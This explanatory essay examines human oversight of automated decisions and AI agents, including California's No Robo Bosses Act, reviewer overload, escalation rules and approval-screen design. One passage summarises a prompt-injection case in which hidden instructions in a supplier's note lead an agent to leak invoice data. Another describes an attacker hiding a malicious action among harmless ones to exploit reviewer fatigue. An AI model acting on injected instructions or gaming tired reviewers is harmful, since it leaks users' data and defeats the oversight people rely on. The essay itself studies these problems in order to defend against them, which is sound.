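The weak point in the corroboration requirement is that the reviewer may rely on the data that produced the output instead of personnel files, samples of work, peer reviews or interviews. Suppose the software marks a warehouse worker as idle for two hours because she was training a colleague and scanned no parcels. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner log will find that they agree. This reviewer is in the same position as the refund reviewer who could see only the agent's summary. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed in June, required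 the reviewer to investigate independently, but the legislature removed that requirement. The Act also does not specify how much time or what training the reviewer must have.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the Act doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the term. Employers will be tempted to say that the score was one factor among many, much as SCHUFA said its clients made the decisions. The Act sensibly addresses this in enforcement proceedings, where an employer shown to have used such a system must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

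An employee whose dismissal rested primarily on software must receive a separate written notice saying so. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output, and give contact details for a person who can provide more information. This person need not be the reviewer, so the employee may never learn who reviewed her case.

Enforcement is modest. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's right to sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final Act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If they caught one missing review in twenty, the expected penalty for skipping a review would be $25, less than the cost of a manager's time for a careful one. They can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees in court, so a large employer that routinely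 skipped reviews would risk more than this sum suggests.

The bill had to be narrow to become law. Newsom had vetoed a broader one in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using innocuous tools. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and in most cases required notice before an employer used the software. Under the narrower law, a delivery driver who works as a contractor gets no human review when an app closes her account.

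### Do mandates make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks laws that require human oversight can do harm. The 41 policies he examined in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) restrict solely automated decisions, insist that a person keeps discretion, or require that the person's input be meaningful. All three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't, because they struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

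If Green is right about that, the presence of a human reassures the public and so lets an agency adopt a faulty or contested system that it might otherwise have had to defend on its merits. It also lets the agency and its supplier blame the caseworker who had the final say when the system does harm. He would rather require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval for both before it starts.

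Cases like the Tempe crash, in which only the driver faced charges, support the claim about blame. The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish because it depends on what an agency would have done without the mandate. If the law would otherwise require agencies to either review decisions properly or forgo the software, a rule that accepts nominal review makes things worse. But Michigan's unemployment agency ran its fraud software with no human in many cases and didn't need a reviewer to make the software seem legitimate. For an agency like that, a mandate at least adds an obstacle. Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly under existing conditions doesn't show that they would still do so with more time and better screens. Green's proposal allows for this by letting agencies use human oversight if they can demonstrate that it is effective.

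Crootof, Kaminski and Price put more of the blame on how lawmakers think about the task. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker who worries that software lacks compassion or common sense adds a person to supply them, expecting a system with the strengths of both. But the combination is a new system with its own problems, such as a bored monitor or a confusing handover. They want the law to regulate that whole system, including the interface, the training and the working conditions.

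Their question about what the human is for also shows some confusion in the three laws. Under the AI Act, the human is mostly there to prevent harm, which requires expertise and a working override. Article 22's right to human intervention is partly about being heard, so the reviewer has to be reachable and willing to listen. In California, the reviewer's task is to "corroborate", which suggests looking for evidence that supports the score, but a reviewer meant to catch errors should look just as hard for evidence against it.

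### Explaining a decision and attributing it

Lawyers who want "meaningful" human oversight still have to say what the reviewer should do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues try to define this using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They treat the software as a machine that can query an outside "oracle", here the reviewer. A query counts only if the reviewer's answer affects which outputs remain possible, and the power to halt the machine does not meet that test.

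| Arrangement | Real queries | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | She can let the €640 payment proceed or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | She sees the agent's work and sets the final amount |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The agent asks which dishwasher leaks, then whether the warranty covers the fault, then what to pay |

They argue that Article 22 generally rules out trivial monitoring, and that regulators currently accept endpoint action as meaningful. On their reading of SCHUFA, lenders formally had an endpoint action, but automation bias had turned it into trivial monitoring. They would prefer the law to encourage involved interaction. The reviewer learns something about what the software is doing from each question, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones.

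They also claim that this improvement unavoidably makes it harder to tell whether the human or the machine caused a failure, because their contributions become entangled in a long exchange. With a single approval at the end, the human's contribution is easy to identify, but nobody can see how the software reached its proposal. So the law must trade off explaining the proposal against attributing responsibility.

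The dishwasher case doesn't support this, because asking the reviewer an additional question improves both the explanation and the attribution. Suppose the agent shows her both orders and asks which one the complaint concerns. The record would then show whether she picked the wrong order or the software used the wrong price after she picked the right one. With a single "approve" button, the log would contain her name in either case.

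The trade-off is more convincing when each answer influences the next question. If a caseworker and a language model exchange thirty messages about whether an applicant's account is credible, an investigator could rerun the software with a different first answer, but its later questions might change, and nobody can know how the caseworker would have answered them. It may be impossible to trace the outcome to one contribution. This is a good reason to expect the trade-off in long, open-ended exchanges, but it isn't a proof, because the formal definitions contain no measure of explainability or responsibility, and the word "unavoidable" rests on the verbal argument.

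Even with a single approval, it is easy to establish that the reviewer clicked but harder to establish whether she should answer for the error. Chiodo and colleagues themselves list delayed warnings, poor interfaces and unrealistic expectations among the causes of failure, and apportioning blame among these is as hard after one click as after thirty messages.

The law can sometimes compensate a victim without tracing the harm to its cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament changed that rule for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one responsible employer, which could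 then seek contributions from the others. A similar rule for AI would spare the person harmed from having to separate the provider's contribution from the deployer's, but it would not settle whether the deployer should discipline its reviewer.

A more practical problem with involved interaction is the time it takes reviewers. If each of four questions takes 90 seconds to answer properly, the exchange takes six minutes, as long as a full review takes now. At a desk that allows 2.5 minutes, reviewers would give four hurried answers instead of one.

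### The case for requiring a person

If the law doesn't require human review, the likely alternative to a hurried reviewer is often no reviewer, as in Michigan. Requiring a reviewer gives people accused by software a human to address, even if the first signature was worthless. In a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation that sponsored the California law, described it as a matter of the dignity of work. An employee can reasonably want a person involved in the decision to dismiss her, even if software would get the facts right slightly more often.

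The right to contest a decision requires a company to listen to objections, so it has to find somebody who understands the case well enough to answer them, which a signature alone can't ensure. Few people appeal, which limits this protection but is a poor reason to remove the right.

Mandates can also give a company a reason to pay for review. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and a breach of Article 22 can cost up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's burden of proof has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If an employer has to prove that a person really reviewed a dismissal, it can use a record of what she examined in its defence and is at risk without one.

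The strength of this incentive will depend on what courts and regulators accept as proof. If a ticked box marked "corroborated" is enough, companies will just add the box. If courts and regulators ask what the reviewer saw, how long she had and whether she ever disagreed, some companies will find that using a slower agent or hiring a few more reviewers costs less than defending the signatures.

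## Rules and designs that force a decision to be made

Slowing the agent down or enlarging the review team gives reviewers more time to decide. Other remedies change who is assigned a case, what reviewers see on screen, or what happens when nobody responds. Most of these remedies shift work, delay or risk to someone else, sometimes the customer.

### A named owner and a deadline

When three reviewers share a queue, each can leave an awkward case for the other two. Suppose the software instead assigns a dishwasher refund to one reviewer when it arrives, with a deadline of noon on Thursday. She can pass the case to the warehouse only if someone there accepts it, and the deadline stays the same. The warehouse staff have no power to authorise the payment, so they can decline the case and it remains with her.

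*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming the owner of a decision when designing the review process, because otherwise no one is accountable for the verdict on an escalated case. It also recommends converting escalation rates into numbers of cases, since a low rate can still produce many of them. At a rate of 5 per cent, an agent that handles 1,440 complaints an hour would escalate 72 of them.

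Many AI-written software changes seem to have no reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, and that only other agents had reviewed a further 23 per cent. Some of these changes may not have needed a human reviewer, and the figures don't show that a named reviewer would have made a judgement.

Assigning cases to individuals can spread the load, but it doesn't add capacity. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a randomised trial at Meta, covering 28,000 people who wrote code changes, in which the software moved less busy experts up its list of suggested reviewers. The workload of the reviewer listed first fell by 18 per cent, but changes did not get through review any faster. The trial also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, to make sure they weren't approving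 changes unread. A company that introduces owners and deadlines should also track how long reviewers spend on each case.

Without a deadline, a case can have an owner and still wait indefinitely. In Tallam's architecture, for example, an agent that escalates stays suspended until somebody responds. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends a strict 14-day time-out for AI-written pull requests and quick rejection of those that come without a plan. This protects maintainers from a growing backlog, but contributors have to resubmit good changes that nobody reviewed in time.

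At 72 cases an hour, each refund reviewer would be responsible for 24 new cases an hour but could judge only ten. After an eight-hour day, she would have 112 undecided cases. She could meet her deadlines only by signing refunds without reading them, and the company could blame her for any mistakes. To avoid this, the company could automatically pass overdue cases to the manager who sets the staffing. The manager couldn't judge 112 cases either, but she could hire reviewers or slow the agent.

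### Limits on what an agent may produce

In June, GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source software, began letting maintainers cap the number of pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Contributors who reach the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another, though drafts don't count and maintainers can exempt people they trust. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit.

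The cap moves the first round of selection from the maintainer to the contributor, who has to decide which changes are worth submitting. This seems fair, since the contributor chose to create the work. Maintainers of several large projects have praised the cap, but GitHub has published only testimonials, not measured results.

The cap also isn't tied to review capacity. If each contributor may have two pull requests open, 500 contributors can still have 1,000 open at once. Some changes also take more effort to review than others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

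Some projects restrict which contributions they accept. Of the 44 documents on the future of pull requests that *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined, 12 propose restricting who may submit them, and only one proposes abolishing both pull requests and human review. The Rust programming language project accepts changes generated by language models only in noncritical code, and only if contributors disclose the use of a model and arrange the change beforehand. Reviewers may close generated changes that don't meet these conditions without discussion. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that projects with AI policies have more disclosure and longer review discussions. This may be because projects that already review carefully are more likely to adopt a policy.

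The refund desk could tie its agent to the reviewers' pace by capping the number of undecided proposals. With a cap of 15, once the queue was full, the agent could add a proposal only when a reviewer decided one. At 30 decisions an hour, a proposal would wait about half an hour, and nobody would have to forecast capacity. However, reviewers could make room fastest by approving refunds unread, so the company would still need to re-review a sample.

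Romanchuk and Bondar list limiting throughput as one way to avoid a responsibility vacuum. This works best where the AI system creates the work. A coding agent that proposes fewer optional improvements leaves fewer to review, and perhaps nobody misses the ones it leaves out. Refund complaints come from customers, so if the refund agent is slowed down, the same number of complaints arrive and wait in an earlier queue.

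### Choosing the default rule

Besanson's rule of refusing any action if nobody responds in time suits a large purchase order better than a refund. Suppose the three refund reviewers judge 30 of the 72 cases an hour properly, the other 42 time out, and 90 per cent of claims are valid. Refusing all 42 would deny about 38 customers an hour a refund they were owed. Paying all 42 would mean about four undeserved refunds an hour, plus some for the wrong amount. The rate of invalid claims might rise once people learned that cases are paid when they time out, especially if they could tell when the reviewers were busy.

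The rule for late claims can also affect how many reviewers a company chooses to employ. If the company refuses late claims, it saves money by employing fewer reviewers. If it pays late claims, understaffing costs it money, which gives it a reason to hire. This is a good argument for paying by default when the applicant has no control over the delay and the payer can afford the mistakes. The argument is weaker for a public fund that cannot recover money paid on false claims, and it doesn't apply when approval could injure someone else.

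Leaving cases pending avoids a wrong refusal or payment, but the customer bears the whole burden of the delay. The company could reduce that burden by paying part of the claim. Its agent can already pay €200 without review, so the default could be to pay €200 after 72 hours and keep the rest of the claim open. The dishwasher customer would have something towards a repair, and the company would risk at most €200 on a case that nobody had read. A reviewer would still have to decide on the remaining €440 of the agent's proposal, so the company would also need a deadline for that decision.

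### Owning a batch or a whole system

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest that organisations should make people responsible for batches of decisions or for a whole system, instead of asking them to sign every decision. They base this on their model and have not tested it.

Suppose the agent pays all 576 refunds in a day and a manager is responsible for the batch. She has someone re-judge a random sample of 50, which takes five hours. If the agent gets one refund in ten wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about 0.9⁵⁰, or half a per cent, so she will almost certainly discover the problem. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, that chance is about 61 per cent, even though roughly six customers were paid the wrong amount.

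The manager can therefore answer for a high error rate, but she usually can't say why one customer received €640. Batch ownership can restore responsibility if she has set an acceptable error rate in advance and can stop the agent and reopen past refunds. But it dilutes responsibility if she only signs the daily total, or if the company answers every complaint with "within tolerance". Cigna's doctors also reportedly signed batches, without anyone sampling the patients' files first. Individual customers still need a way to have their own case judged.

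Romanchuk and Bondar also allow for a company to accept that its system acts autonomously and take on the liability. Customers would get no human judgement before the system acted, but reviewers wouldn't have to sign off on decisions they couldn't understand.

### Approval screens that show combined consequences

A limit on single payments doesn't limit their total. If the refund agent pays the dishwasher customer €160 four times, it pays out €640 without exceeding the €200 limit. A reviewer who saw every payment might still approve them all if each appeared separately.

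Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen for this kind of problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to attach the file to an email to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

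The researchers' monitoring software records the agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks the ancestry of each file:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

Here z′ is a new file, z₁ to z_k are the inputs the agent read to make it, and L is a file's recorded ancestry. As a deliberate precaution, a new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even those the agent copied nothing from.

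The screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action awaiting approval. One sentence then links the action to earlier steps, stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers can open the records behind that sentence but must judge for themselves whether the action breaks the instruction.

In the study, published in November 2026, each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four screens to decide 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

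| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

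Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people with the new screen approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The new screen was meant to reveal violations that depend on a chain of several steps, but people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

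Reviewers took about twice as long with the new screen as with the short description and found the work more demanding. They also refused a few more legitimate requests. In a real office, where few requests are malicious, reviewers might get used to approving everything, and the study doesn't show how well the screen would work then.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software as an automatic gate, which blocked violations and any action it couldn't trace. In simulated attacks on two small language models, the gate reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. When some activity records were missing, the completion rate for legitimate tasks dropped to 77 per cent. The researchers suggest sending untraceable actions to a person instead, which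 would save some legitimate work but lengthen the review queue.

Either tool could add up the four payments of €160 if the rules included a limit on the total. The original dishwasher mistake is harder to catch because, if the agent opened only the wrong order, the recorded history would not include the second order.

### Narrowing an agent's powers during a flood

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes another design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A responsible person writes rules in advance, and software checks each of the agent's acts against them before the act takes effect. The software can allow the act, refuse it, forward it or escalate it to a person. The paper compares this to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Later trades within those settings are fairly attributed to the person who chose the settings, even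 though she did not review each trade.

This is a form of system ownership, and it depends on what the rules leave out. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices.

AULA's rules also govern how often the agent may escalate. If it escalates too often, the rules automatically narrow what it may do or bring in a second approver. Narrowing is the more promising response because it restricts the agent when people can't keep up, whereas at most review desks people spend less time on each case.

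The effect of narrower limits depends on how the software treats acts outside them. If the refund agent's limit drops from €200 to €150 and everything above that goes to a reviewer, the reviewers' backlog grows faster. If the software refuses those refunds instead, the reviewers have fewer cases, but customers owed between €150 and €200 don't get their money. A second approver would add to the load on an overloaded desk, since 72 cases an hour would need 144 reviews from people who can do 30. Anyone able to submit many complaints might also be able to trigger the restriction for everybody else.

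AULA would also train software on the responsible person's past decisions. That software could tighten the agent's limits but not loosen them. If the person consistently approved a type of act, the software could propose a permanent rule, which would take effect only if she accepted it. A tired reviewer who approves everything would produce the same pattern, so the software could propose a rule based on her fatigue. AULA would record each approval against a named person, which would make careless approval traceable but could also make her a moral crumple zone.

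These are proposals. Blycha and colleagues plan to simulate the architecture, and they leave the quality of the human's judgement outside it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) provides the closest quantitative support, using a simulation with 125 possible actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 cases, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated every action, compared with 42 per cent when it escalated only 64 per cent of actions.

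Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88 per cent of the harmless actions, using 50 of them gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success. When it escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100. Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real reviewers.

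The simulation supports sending reviewers fewer actions, but it doesn't show what should happen to the rest. In Turan's model the agent carries them out without review, while an AULA system that narrowed the agent's powers could refuse them. Either approach would protect the reviewer's attention, but unreviewed actions could harm the people they affect, and refusals would leave people without the work they wanted done.

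### Making the reviewer's job doable

A reviewer with enough time can still fail if she can't see how the agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes this problem in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, the answer fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps.

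For another task, the lead researcher used a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could tell at a glance whether the analysis still resembled walking. But if an agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label could shift by one video frame and the graph would still look plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what a system can do, observe what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. In the products they observed, builders mostly offered ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and did less to help people see when to use them. Giving overseers more data won't necessarily help. In a test they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

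They want builders to let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and they want employers to provide time, training, domain expertise and the authority to stop an agent. This would move much of the burden from the user to the companies that build and deploy agents. Their evidence comes mainly from a team whose job was to find agents' mistakes, and they did not test whether their recommendations reduce errors. But these specialists found oversight difficult, so a refund reviewer with 2.5 minutes probably will too.

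Reviewers may also misunderstand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on certain cases, such as unusual answers or students who had narrowly failed.

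The participants then designed screens on paper. They added filters to find important cases, and some groups included reminders to stop or take a break. Two of the four groups left out the choice to accept or reject each test and had only a button to finish the whole task, because deciding on every answer led them back to grading. One group separated finding errors from correcting them.

Faas and colleagues drew on the workshops and research on job design to derive 12 considerations, including variety, a clear role, contact with colleagues and a manageable load. They also warn supervisors against assigning responsibilities that nobody could manage. They didn't test whether the paper designs help people find more errors. Selective checking also disadvantages people whose cases aren't selected. For example, a reviewer might never notice a student who should have had top marks but received a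 comfortable pass.

Removing the "approve" button makes sense if the reviewer is responsible for the batch as a whole. If the company still holds her responsible for each case, removing the button only hides that she never judged most of them.

### Three responses at 72 cases an hour

The refund desk can hire reviewers, raise the limit below which the agent pays refunds without review, or slow the agent. If it hires, it needs at least eight reviewers, five more than now. Suppose that raising the limit from €200 to €500 would let the agent pay 48 of the 72 refunds itself. Suppose also that, if the company slows the agent instead, it sets the rate at 27 proposals an hour, just under what three reviewers can judge.

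| Response | Cases judged per hour | What happens to the others | Who carries the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire five more reviewers | 72 | There are none | The company, through wages |
| Raise the limit to €500 | 24 | The agent pays 48 without review | The company when the agent overpays, customers when it underpays |
| Slow the agent to 27 proposals | 27 | 45 wait in the complaints inbox | Customers, through delay |

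With eight reviewers, the queue formula gives a mean wait of about five minutes. If a reviewer costs €25 an hour, the five recruits cost €125 an hour, or about €3 for each of the 42 extra cases that reviewers can now judge. That is far less than a refund of several hundred euros. But eight reviewers leave little spare capacity, and if one is ill, the backlog grows by two cases an hour.

Raising the limit requires no hiring, and a reviewer would still see the €640 refund. If each case takes six minutes, the mean wait is 6.5 minutes, but the desk would remain overloaded if these larger claims took more than 7.5 minutes each.

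A company that counts only its own losses may also raise the limit when hiring reviewers would be better overall. Suppose the agent gets one refund in ten wrong by an average of €50, equally often in each direction. About five of the 48 unreviewed refunds each hour are then wrong. The company loses roughly €120 an hour on overpayments, slightly less than the €125 it would spend on reviewers, so raising the limit looks cheaper. But customers lose another €120 an hour on underpayments. Careful reviewers could prevent both losses, about €240 an hour in total, but only half of that saving would go to the company.

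Slowing the agent makes the review desk look well run, with a mean wait of 16 minutes, but 360 complaints a day accumulate in the inbox. After 20 working days the backlog is 7,200 complaints, and a customer who complains then will wait about 33 working days for the agent to reach her case.

A temporary slowdown may be reasonable while the company trains new reviewers, especially if it tells customers how long they will wait. Two weeks of a slowdown would leave a backlog of 3,600 cases in the inbox. Eight reviewers have spare capacity for only eight cases an hour, so they would need about 56 working days to clear the backlog. Ten reviewers could clear it in about 16.
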